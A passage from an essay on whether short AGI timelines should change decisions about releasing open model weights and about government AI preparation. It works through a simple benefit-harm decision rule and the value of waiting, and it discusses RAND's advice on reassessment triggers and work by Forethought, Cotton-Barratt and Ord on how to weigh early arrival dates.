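Only p depends directly on the forecast. Dividing both sides by mM gives p × (cC/mM) > 1. To justify publishing, the ratio cC/mM has to be above 10 if p is 0.1, or above 2 if p is 0.5. Moving from a fairly long timeline to a short one therefore changes the decision only if the ratio lies between 2 and 10.

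Suppose publishing in time would lower the chance of a lasting concentration of power by 0.5 percentage points, publishing now would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 points, and the two outcomes are equally bad. The ratio of benefit to harm is then 5, and the right choice depends on the date. If either estimate changes enough, the choice no longer depends on the date.

| Assumption | cC/mM | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
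|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 5 | Wait | Publish |
| Concentrated power is three times as bad as the catastrophe | 15 | Publish | Publish |
| Publishing adds 0.5 points to the chance of catastrophe, not 0.1 | 1 | Wait | Wait |

The range from 2 to 10 is narrow compared with how much people disagree about the arguments for spreading AI and for holding it back. Someone who thinks the ratio could be anything from 0.1 to 100, with each tenfold step equally likely, should give only about a 23% chance that it lies between 2 and 10. Two people who agree that AGI is coming in 2029 can therefore disagree about publishing, while someone who expects it in 2050 may side with either of them.

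The rule leaves out the ordinary benefits of a release, such as cheaper software and outside safety research. If these are worth B, the condition becomes pcC + B > mM. The date matters less when B is large, because most of these benefits come whether or not AGI is close.

The rule also depends on what other developers do. If another company will publish an equally capable model in four months, publishing now changes the risks mainly during those four months, so both c and m are smaller. They probably don't shrink equally, because a criminal can do a lot of harm in four months, while a town or a small business can't gain much lasting bargaining power. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a weaker reason to release a model shortly before other open models than to release one that nobody else would.

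### When the risk of misuse rises too

So far p has changed while m has stayed the same. That is reasonable for a single existing model, because a new forecast doesn't change what the model can do, and the developer can test its hacking and biology skills directly.

But under a policy of publishing every new model, the published models get stronger as AGI approaches. Stronger models can do more harm, and defenders have less time to prepare for each one, so m rises. People also often shorten their timelines because models have turned out to be more capable than they expected, and that should raise their estimates of both p and m.

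Suppose m rises in proportion to p, so that m = kp for some constant k. The condition becomes

p × c × C > k × p × M

and p cancels, leaving cC > kM. The date of AGI has dropped out of the decision. In the example with a ratio of 5, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 was enough to justify publishing. If m also rises fivefold, the ratio falls to 1 and p × (cC/mM) remains 0.5, so the developer should still wait.

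The date matters again if p and m rise at different rates. If p rises fivefold while m only doubles, the left side of the test reaches 1.25 and the developer should publish. If m rises tenfold instead, the left side falls to 0.25, and a shorter timeline becomes a reason to hold the model back. People may draw opposite conclusions from the same date because some treat m as fixed and others expect it to rise steeply.

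The value of c could also change. It might rise near AGI, because a monopoly on a nearly general system gives its owner more power than a monopoly on a chatbot. It might also fall, because the owner of the largest data centres could run thousands of times as many copies as anyone who downloads the weights. We can't tell from a forecast of the date which effect is larger.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

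A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published it. Waiting therefore has value in itself if the developer will learn something in the meantime, because it can still publish the model later.

Suppose publishing a model would bring a benefit of 6 by making power harder to concentrate, and the harm from misuse, in the same units, is equally likely to be 1 or 10. The average harm is 5.5, so publishing now is worth 0.5 on average. A six-month test would reveal the true harm. A developer could wait for the result and publish only if the harm is 1, which would make the release worth 5. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth 2.5 on average.

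If there is a chance p that the benefit disappears during the test, waiting is worth 2.5 × (1 − p), which is still better than publishing now unless p is above 80%. Even under short timelines, the chance that a six-month delay makes a release useless is usually much lower. But if the developer learns nothing from the test, waiting is worth only 0.5 × (1 − p), which is less than publishing at once, so a delay is justified only if it produces information or better defences.

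Power that a small group has gained through AI may be just as hard to take back. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give several reasons in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Human loyalty wavers, but a regime could keep making exact copies of AI systems with fixed values for as long as it wanted. People also couldn't count on a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the group that seized power would control it.

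MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one country has superintelligence, that country no longer has a reason to accept such a deal. Similarly, within a country, nearly everyone might now support rules against a small group taking control of the government, but those who later stand to gain that control would resist the rules.

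The usual advice to keep one's options open is therefore less helpful than it sounds. 80,000 Hours says that ignoring short timelines because experts disagree is like boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. This is a good argument for taking early AGI seriously, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to do with a model's weights. A traveller can avoid the risk by staying at home, but withholding the weights could itself lead to an irreversible disaster.

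Developers can avoid part of this dilemma by letting several independent bodies use a model without giving them its weights. That would make a secret monopoly harder while letting the developer block a user who turned out to be dangerous.

However, access is weak protection against anyone who can withdraw it. When the American government restricted Anthropic's best models in June 2026, customers around the world lost them overnight. A legislature that relied on a company's servers to watch the company could lose access when it needed it most. A law could forbid the company to cut off access without a court's permission, though passing one would take time.

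### RAND's advice: match each measure to its own evidence

In their April 2026 study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues examine the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a country that prepared will only have invested early in testing, monitoring and technical talent, which would be useful anyway.

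Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this argument. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can keep people from using current AI for defence. Restrictions on open-source development can concentrate power in a few laboratories. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. If taken far enough, the argument could justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

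The supposed asymmetry therefore supports preparing for AGI much better than it supports restricting access to AI. If AGI comes late, a testing laboratory will have done little harm, but a ban on open weights that lasted until 2050 might do a lot, including causing some of the concentration of power it was meant to limit.

RAND recommends starting with measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives: technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on the timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is near, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is further off. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their timeline assumptions openly, revisit them as evidence comes in, and respond to different kinds of evidence with different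 policies.

| Policy area | When to act | What has to be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model shows a dangerous capability, even before release | Trusted access to unreleased models, and people able to test them |
| Research and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Steady funding and a supply of trained people |
| Jobs and incomes | When layoffs, wages or productivity visibly change | Money for unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that move with the worker |

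Decisions about distribution fall into more than one of these groups. Testing models before release, speeding up software repairs and giving legislatures technical staff would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045. Rushing to publish frontier weights, or denying chips to a rival to win a race, makes much more sense if AGI is close. Building a domestic chip industry makes sense only if there is time to finish it.

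RAND recommends concrete triggers for reassessment. One is an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. Another is a finding that AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines.

The first trigger could be reached around May 2027. Two working weeks are 80 hours, about three times METR's longest horizon in November, and models would reach 80 hours by then if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months. But people would probably argue about whether the trigger had been reached, because METR's figure is for tidy tasks at a 50% success rate and RAND doesn't say how often the AI must succeed. The second trigger is open to a similar dispute. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, which is close to half,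 but those tasks are only part of research, and the percentage measures how often agents succeeded, not how much of the company's research AI had taken over.

Sarma and colleagues anticipate this problem and advise against triggers that automatically set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these events. They conclude that the right response depends too much on circumstances to fix in advance. But governments may have ignored those milestones partly because nothing obliged them to act, which could be a reason to fix a response in advance. As a compromise, a government could commit to holding a public review within, say, 30 days of a trigger, without committing to a particular outcome.

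Observed capabilities are a steadier basis for policy than forecasts. In a spring 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A government that had tied its rules to his date would have had to rewrite them after one quarter.

Lead times limit what triggers can do. A trigger that comes a year before AGI leaves time only for measures that take less than a year. Governments have to begin slower measures before there is clear evidence they will be needed. RAND gives the example of job losses, where a government can wait for layoffs before paying extra benefits but needs years beforehand to create the system that pays them. Sarma and colleagues admit that under the shortest credible timelines, much of what they recommend wouldn't be ready in time. They take that as a reason to begin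 immediately and to put quick actions first.

### Whether early dates deserve extra weight

Early AGI may also deserve more preparation than its probability alone would justify. Only people working today can prepare for AGI in 2028, whereas many more, including people now at school, will have the chance to prepare for AGI in 2045. If extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, an hour of work on the neglected early case may achieve more than an hour on the later one.

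Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put this into a formula for AI safety work. He compared "soon", meaning AI within 20 years, with "later", meaning AI 20 to 70 years away. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so one more unit of work is worth about 1/r when the total is r. The value of work on the soon case relative to the later case is then

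v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The first term compares how likely the two cases are, the second how relevant today's work would be to each, and the third how much work each will eventually receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the soon case was worth about three times as much, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

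In that model, work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that attention to a problem grows exponentially, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase decades later. Here the value of working on each case depends on its likelihood and on how much work it has already received. The medians were 0.22 and 3, which multiply to 0.66, so work on the later case was worth about one and a half times as much. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and warned that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the result.

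Metaculus now gives even odds of AGI by 2033, so the soon case, which ran until 2035, looks at least as likely as the later one. Changing 0.22 to 1 and keeping the other estimates gives 15 in the first model and 3 in the second, so both now favour the soon case. But those other estimates are 11 years old, and far more people work on AI safety today.

The best time to do work also depends on the kind of work. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) observes that people are nearsighted about the future, so someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong danger, or that others would have solved it anyway. This favours doing specific research late. Changing direction, gaining skills and recruiting others are better done early, because their benefits build up. So is research whose steps must follow one another, since adding more people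 later can't fully make up for the lost years.

In 2014, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while building up a field could be worth ten times as much. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the wait is much shorter, a new field has less time to grow and there is less reason to put off specific work. A group that wants a legislature to have access to frontier models should probably draft the rules now instead of founding an institute to train people who might draft them in 2035.

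The main objection to giving early dates extra weight is that a longer wait can make each effort more effective. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Longer timelines give people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. It also estimates that, if people avoided an AI takeover, the future would be 30 to 50% better with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden takeoff makes extreme concentration of power more likely. It rates 2045 worse than 2035, mainly because authoritarian countries would probably have more influence by then.

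Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in the 2035 case. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in that case does as much good as cutting it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can act immediately may well have that much more influence on the risk in the 2027 case, but donors probably won't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note, and the ranking depends on contestable judgements about how much worse the future would be under Chinese leadership.

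Forethought reaches a different answer for efforts to improve the future after people have avoided a takeover, such as preventing AI-enabled coups. It thinks these efforts probably achieve most if AGI is more than ten years away, largely because people are then more likely to survive to benefit from them. This complicates the argument that a short timeline makes spreading power urgent. Early AGI makes extreme concentration of power more likely, but it also raises the chance that nobody stays in control of the AI, in which case it matters little how widely people shared it.

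Ord proposes that governments and the AI safety community make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, while individuals concentrate on whatever they are best placed to do. This works well for labour and money, because a government can pay one team to prepare for 2028 and another to prepare for 2040. It is less help to a company deciding whether to publish a finished model's weights, because the company can't both publish and withhold them.
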